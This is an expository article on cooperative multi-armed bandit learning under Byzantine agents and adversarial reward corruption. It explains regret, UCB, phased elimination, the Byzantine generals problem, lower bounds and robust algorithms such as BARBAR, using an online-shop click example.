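# Byzantine agents and corrupted rewards in cooperative bandit learning

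## Bandit problems, cooperating learners and Byzantine faults

In cooperative bandit learning, several learners face the same set of uncertain options and share what they find. A typical case is an online shop with many servers. Each time a visitor arrives, a server picks one of K products to show and records whether the visitor clicks. No server knows the click rates in advance, but if the servers share their records, each can find the popular products much sooner than from its own visitors alone. If some servers report false click rates, because of a fault or because an attacker controls them, the question is whether the other servers can still gain from sharing, and how much.

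Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022), in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, use a version of this example in which purchases are the rewards and failed servers give arbitrary advice. They distinguish this from a second problem, in which every server is honest but an adversary tampers with the rewards that the servers observe, as a click-fraud operation might. Both problems leave a learner with wrong numbers, but whether the errors enter through the advice or the observed rewards changes how much damage the adversary can do and which defences work.

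### The bandit model and regret

In a stochastic K-armed bandit, a learner chooses one of K options, called arms, in each of T rounds and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The environment draws each reward independently from the chosen arm's distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the learner. The learner sees only the reward from the arm it chose. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2020) traces the problem to a 1933 article by William Thompson on medical trials. "One-armed bandit" is an old term for a slot machine, and the problem got its name in the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush had a two-armed machine built to study how people learn.

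Write μ_k for the mean reward of arm k and μ* for the highest mean. The gap of arm k is Δ_k = μ* − μ_k, the amount the learner loses on average each time it chooses k instead of the best arm. If N_k(T) counts how often the learner has chosen arm k after T rounds, its regret is

R_T = Σ_k Δ_k · E[N_k(T)],

that is, the expected reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. To keep regret low is therefore to choose bad arms rarely.

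For example, a shop's server might show each visitor one of two products. Visitors click on A with probability 0.55 and on B with probability 0.45, so B has a gap of 0.1. Over a million visitors, a server that always shows A collects 550,000 clicks on average. A server that alternates between the two collects 500,000, for a regret of 50,000, and one that shows B only 10,000 times has a regret of 1,000. But the server has to show B a fair number of times to find out that it is worse. After 100 showings of each product, B still has more clicks than A about 7% of the time, so a server that settled on the leader at that point would sometimes show the worse product from then on.

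### Upper confidence bounds and elimination in phases

Most algorithms for groups of learners start from one of two single-learner methods. One is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which chooses the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses UCB1, a version in which the bonus for an arm with s samples in round t is √(2 ln t / s). The bonus shrinks as the learner samples the arm and grows slowly while the learner chooses other arms.

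Suppose that after 1,000 visitors the server has shown A 800 times with an average of 0.55, and B 200 times with an average of 0.45. The bonuses are about 0.13 and 0.26, so the indices are 0.68 for A and 0.71 for B. The server shows B, despite its lower average, because 200 samples are too few to rule out that B is the better product. If B's average stays at 0.45, its index will fall below A's after about 60 more showings.

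To sketch the proof that this works, suppose UCB1 chooses an arm with gap Δ. Then either the best arm's index has dropped below its true mean, or the bad arm's average is at least a full bonus above its true mean, or the bad arm's bonus is still larger than Δ/2. The first two cases result from sampling error. For any given number of samples, each has a probability of at most t⁻⁴ in round t, and over the whole run they add only a small constant to the number of bad choices. The third case cannot occur once the arm has 8 ln T / Δ² samples. Each bad arm therefore adds at most about 8 ln T / Δ to the regret. In the two-product shop, that is roughly 1,105 lost clicks in a million visitors, compared with 50,000 for the server that alternates.

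With K arms and a gap of Δ for every bad arm, regret is K log(T)/Δ up to a constant factor. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that logarithmic growth is the best possible, so a lone learner can improve little beyond the constant.

That bound divides by Δ, so it becomes useless when Δ is tiny. But choosing an arm with a tiny gap in every round adds only ΔT to the regret. Combining these two facts gives a bound that holds whatever the gaps are. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that UCB's regret is at most of order √(KT log T), and that no algorithm can get below order √(KT) on every problem. Some results on cooperating learners are stated with log(T)/Δ and others with √T, and the two forms are not directly comparable.

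The second method is phased elimination. The learner starts with all K arms active. In phase 1 it pulls each active arm often enough to estimate its mean to within a precision ε of 1/2, and ε halves in each later phase. At the end of a phase, the learner removes every arm whose estimate is more than 2ε below the highest one. Halving ε takes about four times as many pulls, so the phases lengthen quickly. As long as all the estimates are within ε of the truth, the best arm always survives, because its estimate cannot be more than 2ε below the highest, and an arm with gap Δ is certain to be removed once 4ε is smaller than Δ. In the two-product shop, the worse product is removed by phase 6, when ε is 1/64.

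Phased elimination suits groups because the agents need to communicate only at the end of each phase. But one bad estimate of the best arm, if it is wrong by enough, removes that arm for the rest of the run. UCB would eventually try the arm again, because the arm's bonus keeps growing while it is not pulled.

### What learners gain by cooperating

Suppose first that H honest agents face the same bandit and that each sees every reward the others receive. Together they behave like a single learner that makes HT choices, with regret of order K log(HT)/Δ. The exploration needed to identify the bad arms is nearly fixed and the agents split it, so each agent's share of the regret is about (K/H) log(T)/Δ, apart from a small change in the logarithm.

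Agents can get this gain with far less communication. Vial and colleagues describe a scheme from earlier work that divides the K arms into H groups and assigns each agent one group to explore, its "sticky set". Occasionally, an agent asks a random neighbour which arm it currently estimates to be best. The agent whose set contains the best arm eventually identifies it and recommends it, and agents that receive the recommendation pass it on until it reaches everyone. From then on, each agent plays the best arm and explores only its own set. With 100 products and 20 servers, each server keeps testing 5 products instead of 100. The regret per agent is of order (K/H) log(T)/Δ, plus a term for the time the best arm takes to spread. That term does not grow with T, but it can be large when there are many arms and agents or when the gap Δ is small.

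Some groups face a linear bandit, in which each arm is a known vector a of d numbers. An arm's mean reward is the inner product ⟨θ*, a⟩, where θ* is an unknown vector shared by all arms. For example, a might list a product's price, size and age, and θ* might describe how much visitors care about each. A click on one product then helps the learner estimate the rewards of the others, and the learner has only d unknown numbers to estimate, however many products there are. Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, take a regret of √(dT) as the standard for a lone learner, ignoring logarithmic factors. With M honest agents, the regret of each falls to √(dT/M).

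The same accounting explains the new figure. M agents make MT choices in total. A single learner making that many would have a regret of √(dMT), and an equal share of this is √(dT/M). A hundred agents thus cut the regret of each by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a hundred in the logarithmic bound. The factors differ because the logarithmic bound fixes the gap and lets T grow, while the square-root bound allows for the worst possible gap. That worst gap is smaller for a large group than for one learner, because a group with more data is likely to mistake a worse arm for the best one only when the two are harder to tell apart.

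### Servers and networks

In the server setting, agents communicate only through one trusted server. Mitra and colleagues cite robots that report to a central controller and diners who post reviews on a recommendation site as examples. Their server runs a version of phased elimination. At the start of each phase, it tells the agents how often to pull each active arm, dividing the work equally. At the end, it collects one estimate from each agent, combines them and decides which arms to eliminate. All honest agents then continue with the same active arms.

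The network setting has no server. The agents are nodes of a graph, and each receives messages only from its neighbours. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023), an agent sends its neighbours two numbers for every arm, which are how often it has pulled the arm and the average reward. One of the paper's examples is advertising firms that exchange click rates. Each honest agent must decide for itself which of these numbers to use, and two honest agents with different neighbours may decide differently. In the sticky-set scheme, a message contains only the name of one arm.

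Suppose there are M agents, of which H are honest and B are Byzantine. In the server setting, the important quantity is the Byzantine fraction, B/M. In a network, what matters for each agent is how many of its neighbours are Byzantine. Zhu and colleagues assume that at most f of any agent's neighbours are Byzantine, and that the honest agents know f but not which neighbours are Byzantine.

### Where the word "Byzantine" comes from

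The word "Byzantine" comes from research on reliable computers at SRI International. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) considers processors that must agree on a value such as the time or a sensor reading. If all of them work, they can exchange their values and take an average. If one crashes, the others notice that its message is missing and can substitute a default. A processor that keeps running and sends wrong values is harder to handle. It may send different values to different processors, which is called equivocation, and then the honest processors can compute different averages.

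Two years later, the same three researchers retold the problem as a story about an army in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that they wrote it mainly to give the problem a name, because he had seen how much attention a good story brought to another puzzle in computing. The generals were Albanian at first, but the researchers changed this after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper.

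In the Byzantine generals problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal it must be his. This is impossible with three generals and one traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander ordered "retreat". If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 has to attack. If the commander is the traitor, he may have sent each lieutenant a different order. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, if Lieutenant 2 is loyal and the commander orders him to retreat, he has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make the two loyal lieutenants carry out different orders.

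Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell one another what the commander said, and each follows the majority of the three versions he now has, or retreats if there is no majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions, which form a majority. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three versions, so they reach the same decision.

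In general, agreement with f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. Lamport and colleagues derive this from the case of three generals, who cannot cope with one traitor. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, then three generals could cope with one by each simulating f of the 3f generals. The same limit applies to approximate agreement, such as when generals need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

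The problem has a solution for any number of traitors if the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's message. A lieutenant can then pass on the signed order itself, and two contradictory orders signed by the commander expose him as a traitor.

Bandit research adopted this fault model. Zhu and colleagues define Byzantine agents as agents that can transmit arbitrary values and send conflicting ones to different neighbours. The definition assumes no motive. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) deals with a milder case, in which agents may lie about what they know but want to increase their own reward, so an algorithm can try to give them an incentive to be honest. Incentives are no use against Byzantine agents, because a guarantee has to hold whatever they do, even if they gain nothing by it.

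The two-thirds condition applies to generals who must all end up with the same order, and it does not carry over in the same way to bandit learners. An honest learner needs only a good estimate of its own, and it has its own rewards to learn from. Partly for this reason, some groups of learners can cope with any share of Byzantine agents below one half.

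## What each adversary can change

In the Byzantine model, an honest agent that distrusts its neighbours can fall back on its own rewards, because Byzantine agents cannot change them. An adversary who corrupts feedback can change those rewards, so they may not be genuine. The feedback corruption model limits the total size of the alterations, while the Byzantine model limits the number of agents that may misbehave.

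### Feedback corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this model for a single learner. One of its examples is a botnet that repeatedly makes searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement but never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular. Another is a restaurant that disappoints diners for a while because of construction next door. The model covers both deliberate and unintended corruption because it makes no assumption about why the rewards are wrong.

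Hu, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits*, extend the model to a group of agents. Each round goes as follows:

1. The environment draws a reward for every agent and every arm from the arms' fixed distributions.
2. The adversary sees all of these rewards, as well as the history of earlier rounds, and replaces any of them with other values.
3. Each agent chooses an arm and sees only the altered reward of that arm.
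4. The agents exchange messages and report truthfully what they saw.

Write r_{i,t}(k) for the reward that the environment draws for agent i and arm k in round t, and r̃_{i,t}(k) for its value after the adversary has acted. The total corruption is

C = Σ_i Σ_t max_k |r̃_{i,t}(k) − r_{i,t}(k)|,

where the sums run over all agents and all rounds. If every reward is 1 for a click or 0 for no click, the adversary pays 1 each time it changes something for one agent in one round. Because of the maximum in the formula, it can change the rewards of all the arms in that round for the same price as changing one.

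Altering the reward of an arm counts against the adversary's budget even if the learner does not choose that arm. In the version by Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary knows the probability with which the learner will choose each arm, but it has to act before the learner draws one. If the learner chooses an arm with probability 1/10, the adversary has to alter that arm's reward in about ten rounds to falsify one observation. A learner can therefore protect itself by choosing at random. UCB lacks this protection because its next choice is determined by the rewards it has already seen, which the adversary has seen too.

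Papers on this model differ in how they measure regret. Lykouris and colleagues treat the altered reward as what the learner earns. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, use the true means of the arms, on the grounds that fake clicks and fake reviews are of no value to the learner. The alterations change the learner's total reward and the best arm's total by at most C each, so the choice changes regret by at most 2C and matters little when C is small. Hu and colleagues also use the true means, and they count every agent's regret, since all the agents are honest.

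The learner usually does not know C. All three papers give algorithms that work without it, with regret that depends on how much corruption actually occurred.

### Byzantine agents

In the Byzantine model, nobody tampers with the rewards:

1. The environment draws rewards from the arms' fixed distributions.
2. Each honest agent chooses an arm as the algorithm prescribes and sees its true reward. Byzantine agents choose whatever arms they like.
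3. Honest agents report what they saw. Byzantine agents send any messages, and in a network they may send a different one to each neighbour.
4. The honest agents, or the server, combine the messages and continue.

Mitra and colleagues assume that the Byzantine agents have complete knowledge of the system and make up less than half of the group. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) similarly assumes that malicious agents can see everything, plan together and recommend a different arm to each agent that asks. In the networks it studies, a message contains only the name of a recommended arm.

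Byzantine agents can tell lies of any size, as often as they want, so Hu and colleagues compare them to an adversary with an infinite corruption budget. The comparison is apt for the lies, but an adversary with an infinite budget could also falsify everything the honest agents observe, which Byzantine agents cannot do.

A Byzantine agent can lie about anything its messages contain. If agents exchange average rewards and pull counts, it can falsify both, and an inflated count gives a false average more influence when recipients weight reports by the number of pulls. A Byzantine agent can also skip its share of the exploration. In the scheme of Mitra and colleagues, the server cannot check that an agent carried out its assigned pulls, so a Byzantine agent may make up its results. In the sticky-set scheme, the best arm may be only in the sets of Byzantine agents, and then no agent may ever recommend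 it. Feedback corruption cannot directly cause such gaps in exploration, because all agents carry out their assigned pulls, but false rewards may mislead them about which arms to pull later.

Only the honest agents' regret counts, since no algorithm can control which arms the Byzantine agents choose. In the algorithm of Mitra and colleagues, the server needs the Byzantine fraction α, or an upper bound on it, in advance. It uses this value to decide how far an arm's estimate must fall below the highest estimate before it eliminates the arm. A loose bound makes the server slower to eliminate bad arms.

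| | Feedback corruption | Byzantine agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary can alter | The rewards that agents observe | The messages that Byzantine agents send, including average rewards, pull counts and recommended arms |
| What is limited | The total alteration C, over all rounds and agents | The number of Byzantine agents: a fraction α of the group, or f neighbours of any agent |
| When the adversary acts | After the environment draws the rewards and before the agents choose arms | Whenever a Byzantine agent chooses an arm or sends a message |
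| Equivocation | No | Yes in a network; a single server is the only recipient |
| Refusal to explore assigned arms | No | Yes |
| Whose regret counts | Every agent's | Only the honest agents' |
| What the learner must know | Nothing, in algorithms that work for unknown C | α or f, or an upper bound on it |

### Ten agents and two arms

Suppose ten agents of the online shop choose between products A and B, with click rates of 0.55 and 0.45 as before, and report to a central server. In one phase, each agent shows each product 200 times, in random order. For simplicity, suppose the results match the click rates exactly, so each agent would record 110 clicks on A and 90 on B. The server takes the plain average of the ten reports.

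Under feedback corruption, the adversary can look for rounds in which the visitor would click on A but not on B, and swap the two rewards. Each swap counts as 1 unit of corruption, and the agent sees a false reward whichever product it shows. Suppose the adversary does this 22 times to each agent, and each agent shows A in about 11 of those rounds and B in about 11. Every agent then records 99 clicks on A and 101 on B, and truthfully reports averages of 0.495 and 0.505. The server concludes that B is the better product. The attack uses 220 units of corruption in a phase with 4,000 observed rewards. Comparing the reports does not expose it, because they all agree and no agent has correct records.

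Suppose that the rewards are genuine and the tenth agent is Byzantine. It reports an average of 0 for A and 1 for B. The server's average for A is (9 × 0.55 + 0)/10 = 0.495, and for B it is (9 × 0.45 + 1)/10 = 0.505. One false report produces the same averages as 220 altered rewards. But the other nine agents still have correct records, so a server that took the median of the reports would get 0.55 and 0.45, whereas under feedback corruption the median would be just as wrong as the average.

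If the server weighted the reports by pull counts, the Byzantine agent could do more damage. It could claim to have shown A 20,000 times without a click, which would bring A's average down to about 0.05. Without a server, it could send this false report to some agents and a true one to others, so that the honest agents disagreed about which product was better.

The Byzantine agent can also sustain its attack for longer than the adversary that corrupts rewards. If the next phase is four times as long, that adversary must alter 880 rewards to have the same effect again, and it eventually runs out of budget. The Byzantine agent needs one false report per phase, however long the phase is.

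An adversary who corrupts feedback could also target only the tenth agent, making it see a click every time it shows B and never when it shows A. The corruption would total about 320, because the adversary does not know which product the agent will show and has to prepare both rewards in every round. The server would receive the same ten reports as in the Byzantine case and would again get the right answer by taking the median. But the tenth agent is now honest, so its regret counts. Its own records are useless, so it depends on the server to learn that A is better.

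### The non-stochastic bandit

Both models so far keep the fixed reward distributions of the stochastic bandit. In the non-stochastic bandit, also called the adversarial bandit, there are none, and an adversary may set all the rewards. The learner's regret is

max_k Σ_t (r_t(k) − r_t(k_t)),

where k_t is the arm it chose in round t. This compares the learner's total with that of the best single arm on the very rewards that the adversary set.

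A lone learner in this problem can guarantee regret of order √(KT) at best. Honest agents can improve on this by cooperating. *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues, 2016) studies agents in a network who pass on messages that may take several rounds to arrive. If messages travel up to √K steps, the average regret per agent is of order K^{1/4}√T in any connected network. With 100 arms, this is about a third of a lone learner's regret.

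Lykouris and colleagues place feedback corruption between the ordinary bandit and the non-stochastic one. With C = 0, all the rewards are genuine, and with C = T, the adversary can rewrite every reward that a single learner might see. Exp3, a standard algorithm for the non-stochastic bandit, keeps its regret near √T whatever the rewards are, so it may seem able to cope with any amount of corruption.

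Gupta and colleagues explain why this does not help a learner who cares about the true rewards. Suppose that arm A always gives a reward of 1 and arm B always gives 0, and that in each round the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability 1/2. The arms now look identical, so the learner can only guess. Over 1,000 rounds, it chooses B about 500 times and loses about 500 in true reward. Its regret on the altered rewards, however, is close to zero, because the learner and each arm all total about 500, apart from random variation of a dozen or so. The learner earns about 250 less than A in the rounds without a swap, and about 250 more in the rounds with one, when A gives nothing. Exp3's guarantee holds, but only because its measure of regret includes the fake rewards.

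Byzantine agents can also be present in a non-stochastic bandit, a combination Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg studied in 2005, well before the work on Byzantine agents in stochastic bandits. In their model, users choose among products whose quality may change over time. Some users are dishonest, and the honest ones fall into groups with the same tastes. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) describes their approach. Each user learns either a good arm or one other user to whom it can delegate its choices, and that user may delegate in turn. A dishonest user can attract followers, but they find out from their own rewards whether following it helps.

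Christiano considers an easier problem, in which a user sees after each choice how well each of the K options would have done. Users can post these results on a public board, and dishonest users can post anything. Suppose that H of M users are honest and want the same option, and that h = H/M is less than one half. After n choices each, their regret per user is of order √(n(log K / H + log(1/h))), compared with √(n log K) for a user who learns alone. The log K / H term comes from finding the best option, which the honest users do together, and the log(1/h) term comes from each user having to learn whose posts to rely on.

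With 1,000 options and 100 honest users out of 1,000, the expression in the inner brackets is about 2.4, compared with 6.9 for a lone user. Ignoring constant factors, each honest user's regret is about 40% lower than a lone user's. Honest users can tolerate a dishonest majority here because each can test the posts against its own results.

### Random errors and small alterations

Some papers use the word "Byzantine" for weaker adversaries. In *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020), agents send each other individual rewards. When a Byzantine agent creates a message, it reports the true reward with probability 1 − ε and a random draw from another distribution, fixed but unknown, with probability ε. Other agents forward the message unchanged, so all recipients get the same number and equivocation is impossible. The Byzantine agents also choose their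 arms as the algorithm prescribes, and their regret counts toward the total. They cannot time their errors to do the most harm.

The agents run a version of UCB that replaces each arm's average with a trimmed mean and adds σ√ε to the bonus, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This term allows for the error that false reports can still cause after trimming, and it does not shrink as data accumulates. The regret bound therefore contains the factor 1/(Δ − 2σ√ε)², and the bound is useful only if 2σ√ε is smaller than the smallest gap. For products A and B, with a gap of 0.1 and σ of about 0.5, ε must be below about 1%.

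That condition is strict partly because the algorithm pools an agent's own rewards with everyone else's and treats them as equally unreliable, although the agent knows its own are true. An agent that ignored all messages could tell A from B at any ε. Dubey and Pentland tested the algorithm with 200 agents, five arms and an ε of 0.001, and its group regret was far lower than when each agent ran UCB1 alone.

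*One More Step Towards Reality* (Madhushani, Dubey and colleagues, 2021) limits the size of each corruption instead of its probability. An adversary may alter every reward that one agent sends to another, but by no more than ε. It can adapt to what the agents have done so far, and the agents do not know ε. A Byzantine agent in the full sense could replace a reward of 0 with a reward of 1, which this limit rules out when ε is below 1, although the paper presents its model as covering Byzantine communication.

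Their algorithm's group regret bound has a term of order KTMγε, where γ is the number of steps a message travels. Each agent's share is KTγε, which grows in proportion to T. In the shop with two products, if messages go only to direct neighbours and ε is 0.001, this share is about 2,000 lost clicks in a million visitors, ignoring constant factors. The bound for UCB1 without cooperation is roughly 1,105. Over a long enough run, the guarantee is therefore worse for cooperating agents than for agents that work alone.

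Madhushani and colleagues conjecture that the linear growth is unavoidable, citing the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues for a single learner with corrupted rewards. In that setting, any reward the learner sees may be corrupted. But if the adversary alters rewards only in transmission, each agent sees its own rewards correctly and can keep its regret logarithmic by ignoring its neighbours. The conjecture can therefore hold only for algorithms that keep relying on the messages. In an experiment with 50 agents and ten arms, the algorithm had lower group regret over 500 rounds than UCB with or without communication. However, the alterations were random numbers between 0 and ε, so the experiment did not test the algorithm against an adaptive adversary.

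## Learning when rewards are corrupted

A small amount of corruption can make a learner that uses UCB choose a bad arm in nearly every round. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sees which arm the learner chose and what reward the environment returned, and who can alter the reward before the learner receives it. Over T rounds, the attacker needs to alter the rewards by a total of only order log T to do this, and UCB's regret then grows in proportion to T.

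### An attack on UCB with two arms

In the shop example, products A and B have click rates of 0.55 and 0.45. If an attacker erases every click on A and leaves B alone, A's average is 0, so after s showings its UCB1 index is just the bonus, √(2 ln t / s). B's index stays above roughly 0.45. The server therefore shows A only while A's bonus is larger than 0.45, that is, while s is below 2 ln t / 0.45². After a million visitors, that limit is about 136 showings.

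The server shows A about 136 times, and the attacker erases about 75 clicks. The server shows B to everyone else and loses nearly 100,000 clicks, compared with a bound of roughly 1,105 without the attack. With ten million visitors, the attacker would need to erase only about 12 more clicks, and the server would lose nearly a million.

The attack requires little change to the rewards because the attacker alters them only when the server shows A, and the server soon stops showing it. As Jun and colleagues point out, inflating B's rewards would require far more change, since the attacker would have to alter them in nearly every round.

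Their own attack also works when the attacker does not know the arms' means. Each time the learner chooses an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average Δ₀ below the target's, with some allowance for sampling error. If the rewards have standard deviation σ, UCB chooses each of the other arms at most 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀² times. In a simulation with two arms and ten million rounds, UCB chose the worse arm in all but two rounds, compared with 156 rounds in total without the attack. UCB chose the better arm so rarely because the attacker could alter a reward by any amount, and one huge alteration early on kept that arm's average low for the rest of the run. An attacker who can only erase clicks has to interfere more often.

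*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB, and an attack that matches it up to a factor of log log T. It suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that choose at random. But random choice is little help against the attacker of Jun and colleagues, because that attacker acts after the learner has chosen. Under their attack, ε-greedy, which tries a random arm with a small, declining probability and otherwise chooses the arm with the highest average, chose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds. Random choice protects a learner only when the adversary has to act before the learner chooses, as in the feedback corruption model.

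### The unavoidable loss of order C

No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to the corruption budget C. To see why, compare two problems. In the first, arm A always gives a reward of 1 and arm B always gives 0, and in the second, the rewards are swapped. In each of the first C rounds, the adversary sets both rewards to 0, which uses 1 unit of the budget in either problem.

The learner sees only zeros in both problems, so it behaves the same way in both. Suppose it chooses B an average of n times during these rounds. It loses n in the first problem and C − n in the second. The two losses add up to C, so at least one is C/2 or more. Knowing C in advance would not help. Lykouris and colleagues sketch an argument of this kind, and the random swaps of Gupta and colleagues lead to the same bound.

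The argument extends to M cooperating agents. The adversary can set every agent's rewards to 0 for the first C/M rounds, again with a total corruption of C. The agents make C choices in those rounds and have only zeros to share. In one of the two problems, the group therefore loses at least C/2, which is C/(2M) per agent.

These bounds measure regret in true rewards. Exp3 avoids them when regret is measured in the corrupted rewards, but Lykouris and colleagues show that no learner can do this and also have regret of order log(T)/Δ when there is no corruption. A learner with such low regret rarely tries the worse arm, so there must be long stretches in which it hardly tries that arm. By corrupting the rewards before such a stretch, the adversary can make the better arm look worse, and the learner then neglects it for the whole stretch. This can lead to regret of order C.

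Mitra and colleagues cite a related bound from *Corruption-tolerant bandit learning*, a 2019 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Kumar Kshitij Patel and Purushottam Kar. If an adversary can alter the reward in each round with probability η, regret is at least of order ηT. For example, suppose the adversary can alter one reward in eleven, and does so by erasing clicks on A and adding clicks on B. Both products then appear to have a click rate of exactly 0.5. If B were the better product, the adversary could do the reverse, and the server would observe the same click rates. In one of the two cases, the server loses at least 50,000 clicks in a million visitors.

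When η is smaller, the adversary can hide only a smaller gap, so the loss per round shrinks in proportion. Gupta and colleagues show that when corruption occurs at random at a fixed rate, arm elimination has regret of at most order ηT, plus the usual logarithmic term. The bound is therefore close to tight for the worst possible gap.

### Medians and large gaps

The learner can do much better if the gap is too large for the adversary to hide. In *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack*, Guan, Ji and colleagues (2020) let the adversary act with probability ρ in each round and change the reward by any amount. Their algorithms have regret of order log T, even though the number of false rewards grows in proportion to T.

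The algorithms use the median of each arm's rewards instead of the average. If a share s of an arm's observed rewards is false, their median still lies between the ½ − s and ½ + s quantiles of the arm's true distribution, apart from sampling error. The algorithms require that, for some s larger than ρ, the best arm's ½ − s quantile is above every other arm's ½ + s quantile. False rewards then cannot reverse the order of the medians. For normally distributed rewards with a gap of twice the standard deviation, a ρ below about 19% is enough.

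This does not contradict either lower bound. The condition rules out the small gaps that produce a loss of order ηT. The argument for C/2 requires the adversary to falsify every reward in an initial stretch, which it cannot do here because the rounds in which it can act are random.

The condition can be very restrictive for clicks. More than half of visitors click on A and fewer than half click on B, so the medians are 1 and 0, and the ε-greedy version of the method works for any ρ below 5%. If the click rates were 0.05 and 0.03, both medians would be 0, and the method could not distinguish the products even without an attack.

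A median also needs enough samples. If the adversary replaces the best arm's first reward with a very large negative number, median-based UCB may never choose that arm again. Guan and colleagues therefore add extra rounds of exploration, so that by round t the learner has tried every arm a number of times proportional to log t. In tests with ten arms over 100,000 rounds, at attack probabilities of 12.5% and 30%, their two algorithms had logarithmic regret, while Exp3 and median-based UCB without the extra exploration had linear regret.

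### Layers that learn at different speeds

An adversary who can choose when to act calls for a different defence. Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, a relative of phased elimination. The learner pulls the remaining arms in turn, keeps a confidence interval around each arm's average reward, and drops an arm once its interval lies entirely below another's. The adversary can make the learner drop the best arm for good by corrupting the first O(log T) rounds.

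After n pulls of an arm, C units of corruption can shift its average reward by at most C/n, so a learner that knows C can widen the arm's confidence interval by that amount. But wider intervals delay the elimination of bad arms even when no rewards are corrupted.

To avoid this, the learner can run two copies of the elimination algorithm with separate records. In each round it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary does not know which copy the learner will use, so on average only about 1 unit of corruption reaches the slow copy, which then needs only slightly wider intervals. When the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too. If the fast copy runs out of arms, the learner plays one the slow copy has kept.

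When C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). When a layer drops an arm, all the faster layers (those with smaller ℓ) drop it too. If the adversary has 75 units of corruption, as in the attack on UCB, less than one unit reaches layer 7 on average, because that layer runs about once in 128 rounds. The learner does not need to know that layer 7 is the first reliable one, because layer 7 eventually corrects the faster layers.

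However, the reliable layer learns slowly. It needs about 1/Δ² samples to eliminate an arm with gap Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because it runs about once in C rounds, this takes about C/Δ² rounds, and the misled layers may choose the bad arm in most of them. Each such choice adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about C/Δ. With K arms, the regret bound contains a term of order KC/Δ for every bad arm. In the two-product shop, where 1/Δ is 10, each unit of corruption could lose the server 20 clicks or more.

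### BARBAR and the second chance for bad arms

The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, BARBAR, removes the factor 1/Δ from the corruption term. The name stands for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse", and the algorithm never eliminates an arm. It works in epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the learner has an estimated gap for each arm from the previous epoch. Before the first epoch, it sets all of these to 1.
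2. It plans λ/g² pulls for an arm with estimated gap g, where λ is a logarithmic factor. The epoch lasts as many rounds as these plans add up to. In each round, the learner draws an arm at random, in proportion to its planned pulls.
3. At the end of the epoch, it estimates the gaps again from that epoch's rewards alone. In epoch m, no estimate may be smaller than 2^(−m).

An arm with an estimated gap of 1/2 gets 4λ pulls in the next epoch, and one with an estimated gap of 1/32 gets 1,024λ. If corruption makes the best arm look bad, the learner still pulls it a few times in the next epoch, and those pulls can correct its estimated gap.

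The proof depends on how quickly an error fades. Because the learner draws arms at random, C_m units of corruption in an epoch of N_m rounds shift any arm's average by at most about 2C_m/N_m, even if the learner rarely pulls that arm. Later estimates don't use old rewards, so an error in the estimated gaps can affect later epochs only by changing how many samples each arm gets. The error's effect on the estimates shrinks at least eightfold with each epoch, while the largest number of pulls an arm can get grows fourfold. The possible regret from a given piece of corruption therefore halves from one epoch to the next, and the sum over all later epochs is only a constant multiple of the corruption.

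This holds for each arm separately, so the total regret is of order KC + Σ_k 1/Δ_k, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee describes how regret grows in the long run, and its constants are large. In the published version, λ is about 20,000 for two arms, a million rounds and a failure probability of one in a million. BARBAR would then show A and B equally often over the shop's first million visitors and lose about 50,000 clicks even without an attack.

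Gupta and colleagues also show that BARBAR can lose an amount of order KC. Suppose the best arm always gives 1 and the others always give 0. After several epochs, the learner spends nearly all its rounds on the best arm. The adversary then sets that arm's rewards to 0 for one whole epoch, so C equals the length of the epoch. All the arms now look the same, so the estimated gaps fall to the lowest permitted value. In the next epoch, the learner pulls each of the K arms on the order of C times, and all but one of them give 0.

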